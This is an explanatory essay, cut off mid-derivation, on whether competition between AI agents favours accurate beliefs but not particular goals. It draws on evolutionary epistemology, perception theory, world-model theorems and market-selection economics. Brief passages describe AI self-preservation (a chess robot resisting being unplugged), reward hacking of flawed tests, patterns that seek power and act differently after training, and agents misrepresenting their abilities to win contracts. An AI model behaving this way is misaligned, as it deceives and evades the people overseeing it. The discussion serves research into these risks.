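# Does competition between AI systems select for accurate beliefs but leave their values open?

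## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Competition between artificial agents is a form of selection, a process in which some variants persist or spread more than others because of what they do. A common view holds that selection weeds out agents with false beliefs about the world but does not favor some ultimate goals over others. The part about beliefs comes from economics and from evolutionary epistemology, the study of knowledge as a product of selection. The part about goals comes mostly from writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. If the view is right, competing AI systems will end up well informed, but competition will not have determined their goals.

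Suppose two trading agents deal in contracts that pay one dollar if some event happens. One earns money for a malaria charity and the other for a stamp collector. Each hands over the same share of its profits and reinvests the rest. A contract costs 50 cents, and the true chance of the event is 60%. If both agents put the chance at 60%, they buy and gain 10 cents a contract on average. If both put it at 40%, they sell, lose 10 cents a contract on average, and eventually go broke at the same rate. Their different goals don't affect their results, because neither the price nor the payout depends on where the money goes.

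The example is a friendly one. It stipulates that the two agents spend at the same rate, and it swaps their beliefs while their goals stay put. Spelled out, the view makes three claims, and any of them could fail alone:

1. Competition favours agents with accurate beliefs.
2. Competition leaves final goals open, so that among equally accurate agents no goal does better than another.
3. Beliefs and values are separate enough for selection to act on one without moving the other.

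People who hold the view seldom state the last of these, but the view depends on it. If certain goals come with certain ways of seeing the world, then competition that removes false beliefs also removes the goals that come with them.

### Beliefs, values and statements

A belief is a state of an agent that represents how things are and helps guide what the agent does. Beliefs come in degrees, which probabilities can express. An agent's world model is its representation of how its environment behaves and responds to action. Accuracy is how close beliefs or probabilities are to the truth. Calibration is a narrower property. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

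A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being very accurate. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 80% on two days in seven and 10% on the others, and it rains on 80% and 10% of those days respectively. Both are calibrated, but the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, a standard measure of error, is 0.21 for the first and 0.11 for the second.

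Values are what an agent wants. A final goal is something it wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. Both trading agents want money as an instrumental goal, but only one wants stamps for their own sake. In a wider sense, values also include how an agent weighs its goals, such as how much it prefers rewards now to rewards later. Competition could favour patient agents without favouring any particular final goal.

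What a system represents internally may differ from what it says. The collector's agent might publish a cheerful forecast for a company while selling the company's shares. The agent's profits depend on its trades, so the market tests the forecast behind them, whereas a customer who reads only the published forecast rewards what the agent says. With language models, the difference is hard to remove because often only their statements are scored.

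Researchers also disagree about how to identify a machine's goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts two approaches. The behavioural approach lets an observer attribute an intention to a system wherever doing so helps to predict it, while the mechanistic approach treats a goal as a distinct, measurable state of the model. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some work on selection avoids the issue. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) defines alignment by what AI systems do and how that affects their reproduction, and leaves their internal objectives out of the model. This is reasonable for asking which agents win, since competition acts on agents through their behaviour. It is less useful for asking whether beliefs and values are separable, because an observer may find it convenient to divide an agent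 into the two even if the mechanisms that selection alters have no such division.

### Orthogonality and convergence

The idea that competition leaves final goals open relies on two theses from the alignment literature. The first, which Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so accurate belief is a large part of it. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and he sees no level of intelligence that would rule out such a goal.

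Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. Bostrom also coined this name, but he credits earlier work by Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. Even a robot built to play chess would resist being unplugged, because it could not play chess without power.

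Neither the orthogonality thesis nor the convergence thesis is about competition. Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom adds that a possible combination need not be easy to build. An agent with a possible goal could also lose every time it competes. Convergence comes closer to supporting the claim, because if the charity's agent and the collector's agent pursue money in the same way, a process that selects agents by their conduct can't favor one's goal over the other's.

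### The conditions for selection

Biologists often use the conditions for evolution by natural selection given in *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970). Individuals must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit traits from their parents. Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes. He also did not think resources had to be scarce. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one of them divides faster.

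Godfrey-Smith (2007) examined this recipe and its later versions in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, and several of his points apply to machines. Parent and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations. A process can still qualify if humans do the selecting, because the line between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology. He also discusses culling, where one type dies off faster than another and nobody reproduces. He is inclined to treat culling as a part of natural selection that is insufficient alone. It does qualify under a broader definition that counts persisting as well as spreading. A market that bankrupts bad traders without copying good ones is an example of culling.

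The three conditions have a compact mathematical form in the Price equation, on which Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relies to extend Darwinism beyond biology, since it contains no reference to genes. When each new generation copies a trait exactly, the equation reduces to:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z is the trait and w is fitness, meaning how strongly the process favours a variant. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to be fitter. If z is accuracy, the claim that competition favours accurate beliefs means that this covariance is positive. The claim that final goals stay open means that the covariance is about zero when z is 1 for agents that work for the charity and 0 for all others.

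The equation also shows why separateness matters, because a covariance includes every association, whatever its cause. If the agents working for charity happened to be better forecasters, their goal would spread along with their forecasts, even though the goal itself did not contribute to their success.

### Four kinds of competition

Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions. They can differ in their goals, world models and planning ability; new versions copy, imitate or learn from old ones; and the more accurate, efficient and adaptable agents are more likely to spread. This is a fairly convincing argument that selection will happen, but it doesn't show what selection will favour. That depends on the kind of competition, and AI systems face at least four.

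| Competition | What varies | What carries over | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Patterns of computation inside one model | The model's weights, from one update to the next | A higher training score |
| Choice by developers and customers | Models and products | Code, data and methods that makers reuse and rivals copy | Adoption, and the computing power that follows |
| Markets | Traders' beliefs and strategies | The trader and its wealth, from one round to the next | Profit, and staying solvent |
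| Direct contests | Rival agents' strategies | Strategies that winners keep and others imitate | Beating the opponent |

Training is the least obvious case. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts them step by step to reduce error. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) treats this as variation and selection within a single network, in which helpful weight patterns grow and the others shrink. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, applies the same idea to motives. In its account, selection acts on "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the model that influence its actions and gain influence when those actions score well.

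In the essay's example, a coding agent is rewarded for the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model that judges the work. If some of the tests are wrong, a pattern that aims to pass every test scores higher than one that aims only at correct code. Patterns with very different motives can also tie for the top score. One may seek reward for its own sake, while another seeks it as a means to later power. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that such patterns can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards.

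The biology may not apply to whole models. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) points out that heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI systems, many of which are monolithic models that cannot generate variants. Developers supply the variation when they build new versions, and they and their customers then choose among the results.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) argues that when AI systems design their own successors, humans will, at least initially, decide which systems get computing power and hence which lineages grow. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, call such cases "breeder" scenarios, as opposed to "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, approve of the distinction but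 object that it still lacks measurable thresholds. Breeders can select for any trait they can detect, and that may include a final goal. They can also mistake the appearance of a trait for the trait itself. Hendrycks lists both being useful and only appearing useful among the traits likely to spread.

In a market where agents win and lose wealth, selection happens without anyone choosing the winners. A trader who forecasts better than the market price tends to gain at the expense of the others, and a bankrupt trader drops out. This rewards traders for being less wrong than other traders, but only in beliefs they bet on, about questions that some contract covers.

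In direct contests, agents face opponents who want to exploit their errors. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), given in March 2008, describes how rivals look for an agent's irrationalities and use them to take its money, which pushes it towards rational behaviour. He also recognised that economics and evolution put pressure only on errors that competitors are currently exploiting. Bostrom makes much the same point about an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent. A clever bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. If the agent never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, it loses little from the inconsistency.

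Competition can also reward agents for giving others false beliefs. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites a bidding arena that Ying and colleagues built, where agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions as they went. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

In their own experiment, Pilgrim and colleagues built a market that met the three conditions, then varied what it charged agents for. Twenty agents, all running the same language model with differently worded instructions, answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each earned 100 units of currency per answer, right or wrong. In one version, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When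 an agent's balance fell below zero, it left the market and was replaced by a new agent, whose instructions were a reworded copy of those used by one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the market's rules or their own results, so they could not have been following a deliberate strategy.

Over ten runs of each version, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when errors cost money, and fell from 37% to 10% when words did. In a control version that removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone may have led the agents to work more carefully. Selection therefore probably doesn't explain all of the rise to 94%, though it does explain the fall to 10%.

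Accuracy fell in the second market even though wrong answers earned no reward. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and also get more sums right, so penalizing token use lowered accuracy too. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. If beliefs and values are linked in the same way, competition over beliefs will also change values.

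## Why would selection favour accurate beliefs?

In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, agents became more accurate when they had to pay for errors and less accurate when they had to pay for words. Many philosophers have argued that natural selection also penalises errors, because mistakes make animals less likely to survive, so the survivors should be broadly right about the world. This argument has serious critics and holds only under certain conditions, the most important of which is probably that the agent has many different things to do.

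### Knowledge as trial and elimination

In Karl Popper's version of evolutionary epistemology, scientists propose theories, try to refute them, and keep those that have passed the tests so far. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, requiring theories to be falsifiable, as Popper did, amounts to requiring that they can undergo selection. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper compared Einstein with an amoeba. Both proceed by trial and error, but the amoeba dies of its errors, whereas Einstein can write down a theory, look for its faults and discard it.

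The psychologist Donald Campbell, who coined the term "evolutionary epistemology", applied the idea to everything from genetic mutation to scientific models. In what he called blind variation and selective retention, new attempts arise without foreknowledge of which will succeed, and some process keeps the ones that do. *Without Miracles*, a book about selection theory, contrasts this with passive induction, the older view that minds absorb associations from experience.

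Campbell also saw that one selection process can replace another. A blind animal discovers a rock by colliding with it, whereas a sighted animal can look at a route and reject it before taking a step. Vision then eliminates routes that collisions would otherwise have eliminated. This prevents injuries only if the animal sees obstacles roughly where it would have hit them.

The philosopher W. V. Quine wrote that creatures whose inductions always fail show a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency" to die before they have offspring (quoted by Quotewise). He had in mind a fairly modest kind of knowledge. In a passage that appears in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he traced people's sense of which things are alike to natural selection, to the extent that this sense helps them make simple predictions with reasonable success. For example, an animal that groups berries by colour will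 do well where colour predicts poison. Quine thought that science later replaces this animal sense of similarity with a more objective one, which suggests that he didn't expect natural selection alone to make it fully accurate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* separates the evolution of brains and senses from the evolution of ideas and scientific theories. Eyes improve because animals with worse eyes leave fewer descendants, whereas theories survive when people keep them, whether because they predict well or because they flatter the people who hold them. So good eyesight in animals is no evidence that public competition between theories produces good theories. AI systems undergo both kinds of selection. Training shapes a network somewhat as evolution shapes a brain, while an agent that drafts, tests and revises a forecast is selecting among ideas in the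 way Popper described.

### Complex and hostile environments

Many organisms do well without anything like beliefs. Godfrey-Smith asked when beliefs are worth having, and in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996) he argued that cognition exists to help agents deal with environmental complexity, meaning variety in the conditions that matter to them.

Selection favours tracking a condition only if the condition varies enough, and the cues are accurate enough, for the benefit to outweigh the burden of tracking it. Suppose a pond animal can grow protective spines, and predators live in 30% of ponds. The animal scores 1 if it has spines when predators are present or lacks them when predators are absent, and 0 otherwise. If it never grows spines, it scores 0.7 on average. If it follows a chemical cue that is right 80% of the time, it scores 0.8, minus whatever the burden of the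 sense organ takes off its score. If the organ lowers the score by 0.15, the animal does better without it. If predators live in only 5% of ponds, the animal does better to ignore the cue even if the organ doesn't lower its score at all, because never growing spines now scores 0.95. The agents that paid for every token in Pilgrim and colleagues' market were in the same position as the animal whose organ lowers its score by 0.15.

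In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny considered the effect of other agents. Unlike the weather, predators, prey and rivals often try to mislead. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. A male that relies on a single cue is easy to fool. Sterelny argued that such deception creates pressure to track the same fact through several cues, which he called robust tracking, because a rival then has to fake all of them at once. He also thought that hostility helps explain why some animals have something like beliefs, which represent a feature of the world and can inform many kinds of action, while simpler animals have only fixed responses to fixed signals.

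In markets, some traders place large orders that they intend to cancel, so that others will see demand that isn't there. This is called spoofing. An agent that estimates demand only from the list of open orders will repeatedly lose money to these traders. If it also looks at completed trades, and at which orders tend to be cancelled, it becomes harder to cheat.

The strongest case for selection towards accuracy is that opponents exploit errors. In a passive environment, a false belief harms an agent only when it happens to matter, whereas an opponent who gains from the error will make it matter more often. But opponents attack only the errors they can gain from, and they improve too, so an arms race can leave both sides more sophisticated without making either better informed. An agent can also protect itself by not responding at all. A male firefly that ignores every flash is safe from predators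 that imitate females' flashes, but it also never mates.

### Does selection reward truth or only behaviour?

All these arguments assume that an animal needs true beliefs to behave in ways that help it survive. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), the philosopher Alvin Plantinga denied this. He imagined a prehistoric man called Paul who would like to be eaten. Whenever Paul sees a tiger, he runs away to look for a more promising one, because he thinks this one is unlikely to eat him. His belief is false, but combined with his desire it gets him away from the tiger, and selection acts only on his behaviour. Plantinga concluded that if evolution is true and nothing guided it, people have no good reason to expect their beliefs to be reliable, including their belief in evolution.

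Stephen Stich reached a similar conclusion in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) from a more ordinary premise, that some errors do more harm than others. If one unfamiliar mushroom in ten is deadly, a forager who believes they all are will be wrong about nine in ten but will outlive a forager who judges most of them correctly. One way of forming beliefs can therefore produce more errors than another and still leave more descendants. Christopher Peacocke gave an example about perception, according to a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019), in which a prey animal sees a predator 30 feet away as if it were 20 feet away, which makes it more likely to survive.

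Stich's objection is weaker against agents that hold beliefs in degrees. A forager can correctly put the chance of poison at 10% and still leave the mushroom alone, because dying is much worse than going hungry. Its caution then comes from its values, and its beliefs can stay accurate. This assumes that the animal has the capacity to store a probability and weigh it against the stakes. A simple animal may have only two states, "eat" and "avoid", and selection will then set the threshold between them according to how much harm each kind of error does.

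A false belief can suit one purpose, but its errors are much harder to cancel out when the same belief has to serve many. Plantinga's Paul thinks the tiger is unlikely to eat anyone, so if he needs somewhere to leave his sleeping child, the spot beside the tiger looks fine. He would need another peculiar desire to save the child, and then another to protect his goats. Peacocke's prey has the same difficulty if it misjudges all distances and not just those to predators. If it sees a 30-foot stream as 20 feet wide, it will jump and land in the water.

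### Perception tuned to payoffs

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators have made a mathematical case that selection need not favour accurate perception. In their interface theory of perception, what we perceive is like the icons on a computer desktop, which help people use the machine without resembling anything inside it. Mark et al. (2010) argued that such an interface also saves the time and energy that detailed information requires. Hoffman and Singh (2012) pointed out that fitness depends on the organism, its state and its action as well as on the world, so perception tuned to fitness need not match the world.

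*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. In the paper's example payoff function, salt levels run from 1 to 11, and laying eggs at each level is worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The frog can see each pool only as red or green. An accurate frog, in the sense used in this debate, respects the order of the levels, for instance by seeing 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green. Its red pools are worth 9.2 on average and its green pools 11, so the colours hardly help. A payoff-tuned frog sees levels 4 to 8 as green and both extremes as red, so it can't tell nearly fresh water from brine. But its green pools are worth 17.6 on average and its red ones 4, so it will leave more offspring than the accurate frog.

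*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) offers a general theorem about two organisms that take turns choosing between territories, which they know only through their senses. Both have the same senses and know how common each state of the world is and what it is worth to them, but they use their sensations differently. The "Truth" organism works out the most probable state of the world given each sensation, then chooses the sensation whose most probable state is worth most. The "Fitness-only" organism averages the payoff over all the states that could have produced each sensation, weighted by how probable each state is given that sensation, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

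The paper's example has three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. The best food makes up one-seventh of the supply and the others three-sevenths each. The foods worth 20 and 3 produce sensation B three-quarters of the time and sensation A otherwise, while the food worth 4 produces A three-quarters of the time and B otherwise. A most likely comes from the food worth 4 and B from the food worth 3, so a Truth organism chooses A. On average, though, A is worth 5 and B is worth 6.6, because the best food produces one in five B sensations. The Fitness-only organism therefore chooses B and drives the Truth organism to extinction.

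According to the theorem, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with probability at least (k − 3)/(k − 1), where k is the number of distinct sensations. This lower bound is one-third for four sensations and 98% for a hundred. Prakash and colleagues derived it by counting the ways the two strategies could favour the same territory, assuming that payoffs are unrelated to how common each state is. Real environments aren't random draws from all mathematically possible environments, so the bound doesn't estimate how often dominance occurs in nature.

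The Fitness-only organism relies on correct probabilities, which is a larger problem for the conclusion that trying to estimate the true state of the world brings no evolutionary benefit. If it thought that the best food made up 2% of the supply, with the rest split equally between the other two, it would value A at about 3.9 and B at about 3.7, choose A, and earn 5 like the Truth organism. The Truth organism loses because it discards everything except its best guess, like a doctor who treats every patient for the most likely disease and ignores a less likely one that kills. If accuracy means having probabilities close to the truth, the winning Fitness-only organism is fully accurate.

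That reply answers the theorem but not the example of the payoff-tuned frog. The payoff-tuned frog has an advantage because of how it sorts pools into colours, and the accurate frog couldn't recover the information its own two colours leave out, however carefully it reasoned afterwards.

### Many goals, one perceptual system

Berke and colleagues answered the frog example by giving the frog a second goal. Suppose it also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water, and that feeding is worth 20 at salt level 1 and 2 less at each level after that. The average values of the pools become:

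| Frog | Laying eggs: red pools | Laying eggs: green pools | Feeding: red pools | Feeding: green pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 9.2 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| Payoff-tuned | 4 | 17.6 | 10 | 10 |

The payoff-tuned frog can learn nothing about food from its colours. If each frog feeds once for every time it lays eggs, the payoff-tuned frog still wins slightly, by 27.6 to 27. If each feeds twice for every time it lays eggs, the accurate frog wins by 43 to 37.6. Adding a second goal doesn't guarantee that the accurate frog does better overall, but it puts the payoff-tuned frog at a disadvantage when that goal depends on distinctions its colours leave out.

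An animal could avoid this disadvantage if its perception changed with its goal, so that the same pool looked green to a frog with eggs to lay and red to a hungry one. Berke and colleagues doubt that human perception works like this. Two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them, which suggests that what people know and want has little influence on how things look. The argument depends on this claim, which psychologists still dispute.

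To test the idea, Berke and colleagues simulated the evolution of agents that saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as one of two colours. Each run began with 1,000 agents with randomly assigned colours, about 99% of which were inaccurate. Every agent made 100 choices between resources. It knew which payoff function applied to each choice, but it had to use the same colours throughout. Agents then reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, and each of a newborn's 11 colours had a 0.1% chance of switching. The simulations ran for 1,500 generations, with 1,000 runs for each number of payoff functions.

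With one payoff function, accurate perception was the most common strategy at the end of only 8% of runs, much as Hoffman's group had found. The share rose to 12% with five payoff functions, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000. The need for so many functions makes the effect look weaker than it is, because the researchers drew them at random and many were alike. When they instead chose pairs by how much the two functions overlapped, accurate perception was the most common strategy at the end of 91% of runs with about 50% overlap and all runs with about 10%.

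Accuracy is a weak requirement here. With two colours, an agent counts as accurate if it divides the scale at a single point. The simulation also assumes that similar amounts have similar payoffs, and Berke and colleagues expect specialised perception to return if an animal can perceive more dimensions than it has tasks. They suggest that a dung beetle, which may have just one use for its ball of dung, could manage well with an interface. Still, the simulations provide a reason why extra goals should make perception truthful. Hoffman and Singh had seen no principled reason for this and had left the question open.

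Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, turned that reason into a theorem. An organism with one fixed way of perceiving has to decide which states of the world to lump together. The cost of lumping states v and w together grows with the average, over all its tasks, of

(payoff in v − payoff in w)²

For the frog, salt levels 1 and 11 are equally bad for eggs, so if laying eggs were its only task, confusing them would make no difference to its payoff. For feeding, the payoffs are 20 and 0, and the squared difference is 400. If half of the frog's tasks are feeding, the average squared difference across tasks is 200. Selection favours ways of perceiving that distinguish every pair of states with a positive average, as far as the organism's capacity allows, and neither favours nor penalises distinguishing the rest. Dalla Riva calls this "ecological veridicality" and derives as a special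 case the result that interfaces win when there is only one task. When capacity is short, selection favours the distinctions that matter most often or affect payoffs most. A variety of tasks therefore produces accuracy about whatever the tasks involve, and adding tasks can create more distinctions worth making but cannot remove any.

Dalla Riva also recounts an objection that B. L. Anderson raised in 2015. An animal that perceives only how good or bad its salt level is can tell that something is wrong, but not whether it needs more salt or less. To correct the problem, it has to perceive the level itself. So even an animal with a single need may require accurate perception if what it must do depends on its current state.

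### What capable agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt reached a similar conclusion about artificial agents in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They proved that an agent which keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its training or architecture. A causal model represents what would happen if someone intervened, which correlations alone don't reveal. For example, an agent that knows only that wet streets and umbrellas tend to occur together will wrongly expect umbrellas when a burst pipe wets the street, because it doesn't know that rain causes both.

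*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) kept the environment the same and varied the goals. It assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and at least two possible actions. The probability of moving to any given state is fixed and depends only on the current state and the action. The agent sees the state fully and always takes the same action in the same situation. Each goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching a workshop, picking up a tool and then repairing a machine, or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

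The theorem also needs the agent to be competent, and it expresses this as a limit on regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. With δ = 0.1, it must do at least 90% as well as a perfect agent. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who can observe only the agent's choices can then estimate every transition probability P in its environment, with an error of at most

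√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that work like bets. For example, an agent might have to push a door ten times, after committing to either at most six openings or more than six. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, the chance of more than six openings is about 65%, so a competent agent should choose that. If the choice is instead between "at most seven" and "more than seven", it should choose "at most seven", which has a chance of about 62%. This switch shows that the agent behaves as if the door opens about seven times in ten. Longer sequences of pushes give more precise estimates, just as a thousand tosses of a coin give a more precise estimate of its bias than ten do.

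For a transition that happens half the time, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals (n) | At least 90% as good as the best (δ = 0.1) | At least 10% as good as the best (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals with a thousand steps must have a fairly accurate model, because small errors about each step would ruin a plan that long. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a transition has a 1% chance, an agent that does at least 90% as well as possible on goals with 101 steps could still misjudge that chance by about 1.5 percentage points, so it might treat the transition as impossible.

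The requirement does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues consider an agent whose every goal must come true immediately after its first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices place no useful limit on any transition probability. If it has one attempt to get through either of two doors, it needs to know only which is likelier to open. It will make the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 20% or 51% and 50%. The size of each chance starts to matter when the agent has to compare plans with different numbers of steps. A contest that scores agents one move at a time may therefore reward them for ranking actions well but do little to select for an accurate world model.

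Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which was smaller for agents that could handle deeper goals and shrank at about the rate the theorem would predict. The environment was small and artificial, but the test suggests that the result still roughly holds when its strictest assumption fails.

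The theorem answers part of Plantinga's objection. An agent can't succeed at enough goals that take many steps unless its behaviour carries accurate information about the world. But that information is in the pattern of the agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows or whether it uses a model to plan. Paul's choices would carry accurate information too if each of his false beliefs were paired with a desire that cancelled its effect on his behaviour.

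Several papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided that δ is below one-half. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, goals that offer a choice between only two sequences are enough. The theorem holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent needs the right probabilities to make its first choice, after which it can act at random until it succeeds, perhaps without noticing. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, it would no longer need to know the underlying world, and he warns that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. Both caveats matter for competition, where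 agents usually have deadlines and receive rewards for observable results.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the requirement that agents be competent at every goal with one that they perform well on average over a set of test goals. He also covers agents that act at random or have only partial information, and shows that those with partial information need something like memory to distinguish histories that lead to different futures. He concludes, much as Dalla Riva does, that agents must represent the distinctions that their tasks test, and that no theorem of this kind can show that they must represent any others. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also addresses memory, and notes that other researchers have extended the 2024 result on causal models to sequences of decisions.

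The sharpest criticism comes from *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It proves that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it falls short of the required standard. This doesn't refute the 2025 theorem, which sets a limit on depth, but it means we can't assume that an imperfect agent meets the same standard at all depths. Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's model one transition at a time. An agent might model a website's login page very well, because most of its tasks go through that page, but be completely wrong about pages it never needs. However, the procedure takes the true probability as an input, so an evaluator can use it only where that probability is already known.

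This patchwork is probably the most realistic picture of what selection produces. It also means that having varied goals favours accuracy. An agent that does one short job can get by with a convenient false belief, as the dung beetle might, but an agent that does many long jobs has to be right about whatever those jobs have in common. Instrumental goals can supply this variety even when the agent has only one final goal. An agent that wants only to raise money for a malaria charity may still have to forecast prices, negotiate with suppliers and detect fraud, and each of these tasks tests different beliefs about the world.

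None of these results favours one final goal over another. In the theorems, the researcher gives the agent a goal and evaluates how well it performs, without accounting for anything the agent might want for its own sake. Richens and Everitt point out that a causal model can be used to find good policies for any objective that concerns the variables it covers. The stamp collector's agent could therefore use the charity's model without changing any of its probabilities.

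## What decides which traders survive in a market?

The theorems about world models take an agent's goal as given and don't cover whether that goal helps the agent outlast others. Economists have studied this question for traders, who gain and lose wealth at one another's expense and differ in both their preferences and their beliefs. For one class of markets, they have proved that accurate beliefs and patience help a trader survive, and that its other preferences make no difference. Outside that class, other preferences matter too, and traders with false beliefs can win.

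### Profits as a test

The argument began with firms. Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that a firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever the reasoning or motive behind its decisions. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, not make the largest possible profit. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, arguing that firms which happen to act as if they were maximising profits gain the resources to expand, while other firms lose theirs. He concluded that economists can assume that the firms they observe maximise profits.

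This doesn't hold when profits are uncertain, as Dutta and Radner showed in 1999. They studied firms that try to pay their owners the most valuable stream of dividends. Such a firm keeps a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. A firm that holds back more money than its owners would like may survive forever. So the best way to serve a goal can differ from the best way to survive, even for a firm that knows all the odds.

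Paul Cootner applied the argument to investors in 1964. He wrote that if some traders forecast prices better than average, they would accumulate wealth, their forecasts would carry more weight, and prices would move closer to true values. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call the claim that markets move wealth to the traders with the most accurate beliefs the market selection hypothesis. They add that economists long relied on it before anyone tested it formally.

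### The survival index

*Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni 2000) and *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley 2006) show when the hypothesis is true. In the simplest version of their model, a fixed number of traders live forever, and one of several events happens in each period. The chance of each event is fixed, and so are the traders' beliefs about those chances.

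A trader has three characteristics. Its belief assigns a probability to each event. Its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one, so more patient traders have higher ones. Its payoff function measures how much it gains from each amount of consumption, the economists' term for spending on its goals. Consumption is money spent on fighting malaria for the charity's agent and money spent on stamps for the collector's agent.

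The proof assumes that the payoff function always rises with consumption, that each extra unit adds less than the one before, and that the value of an extra unit rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A collector who wants only one particular stamp doesn't fit, because he has no use for more money once he owns it. The proof also assumes that markets are complete, meaning traders can buy or sell a contract on every possible event, and that total resources stay between fixed limits, so nobody's consumption can grow for ever.

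Traders plan how much to consume after every possible sequence of events, or history. Each trader adjusts its plan until an extra dollar would bring it the same expected benefit in every history. For a history that lasts until period t, this gives

β^t × p × u′(c) = m × price

where β is the trader's discount factor, p is the probability it assigns to the history, and u′(c) is the benefit of one more unit of consumption, known as marginal utility. The number m is a constant that depends on the trader's wealth. All traders face the same prices, so dividing trader A's equation by trader B's removes the price:

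u′A / u′B = k × (βB / βA)^t × (pB / pA)

Here k is another constant. The next step is to take the logarithm of both sides and divide by t. The constant then becomes negligible as t grows. In a long history, each event happens about as often as its true chance implies, so the average of log(pB / pA) per period approaches the relative entropy of A's belief minus that of B's. Relative entropy measures how far a belief lies from the true probabilities:

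relative entropy = sum over all events of true chance × log(true chance / believed chance)

It is zero if the belief is correct and positive otherwise. Putting these together gives

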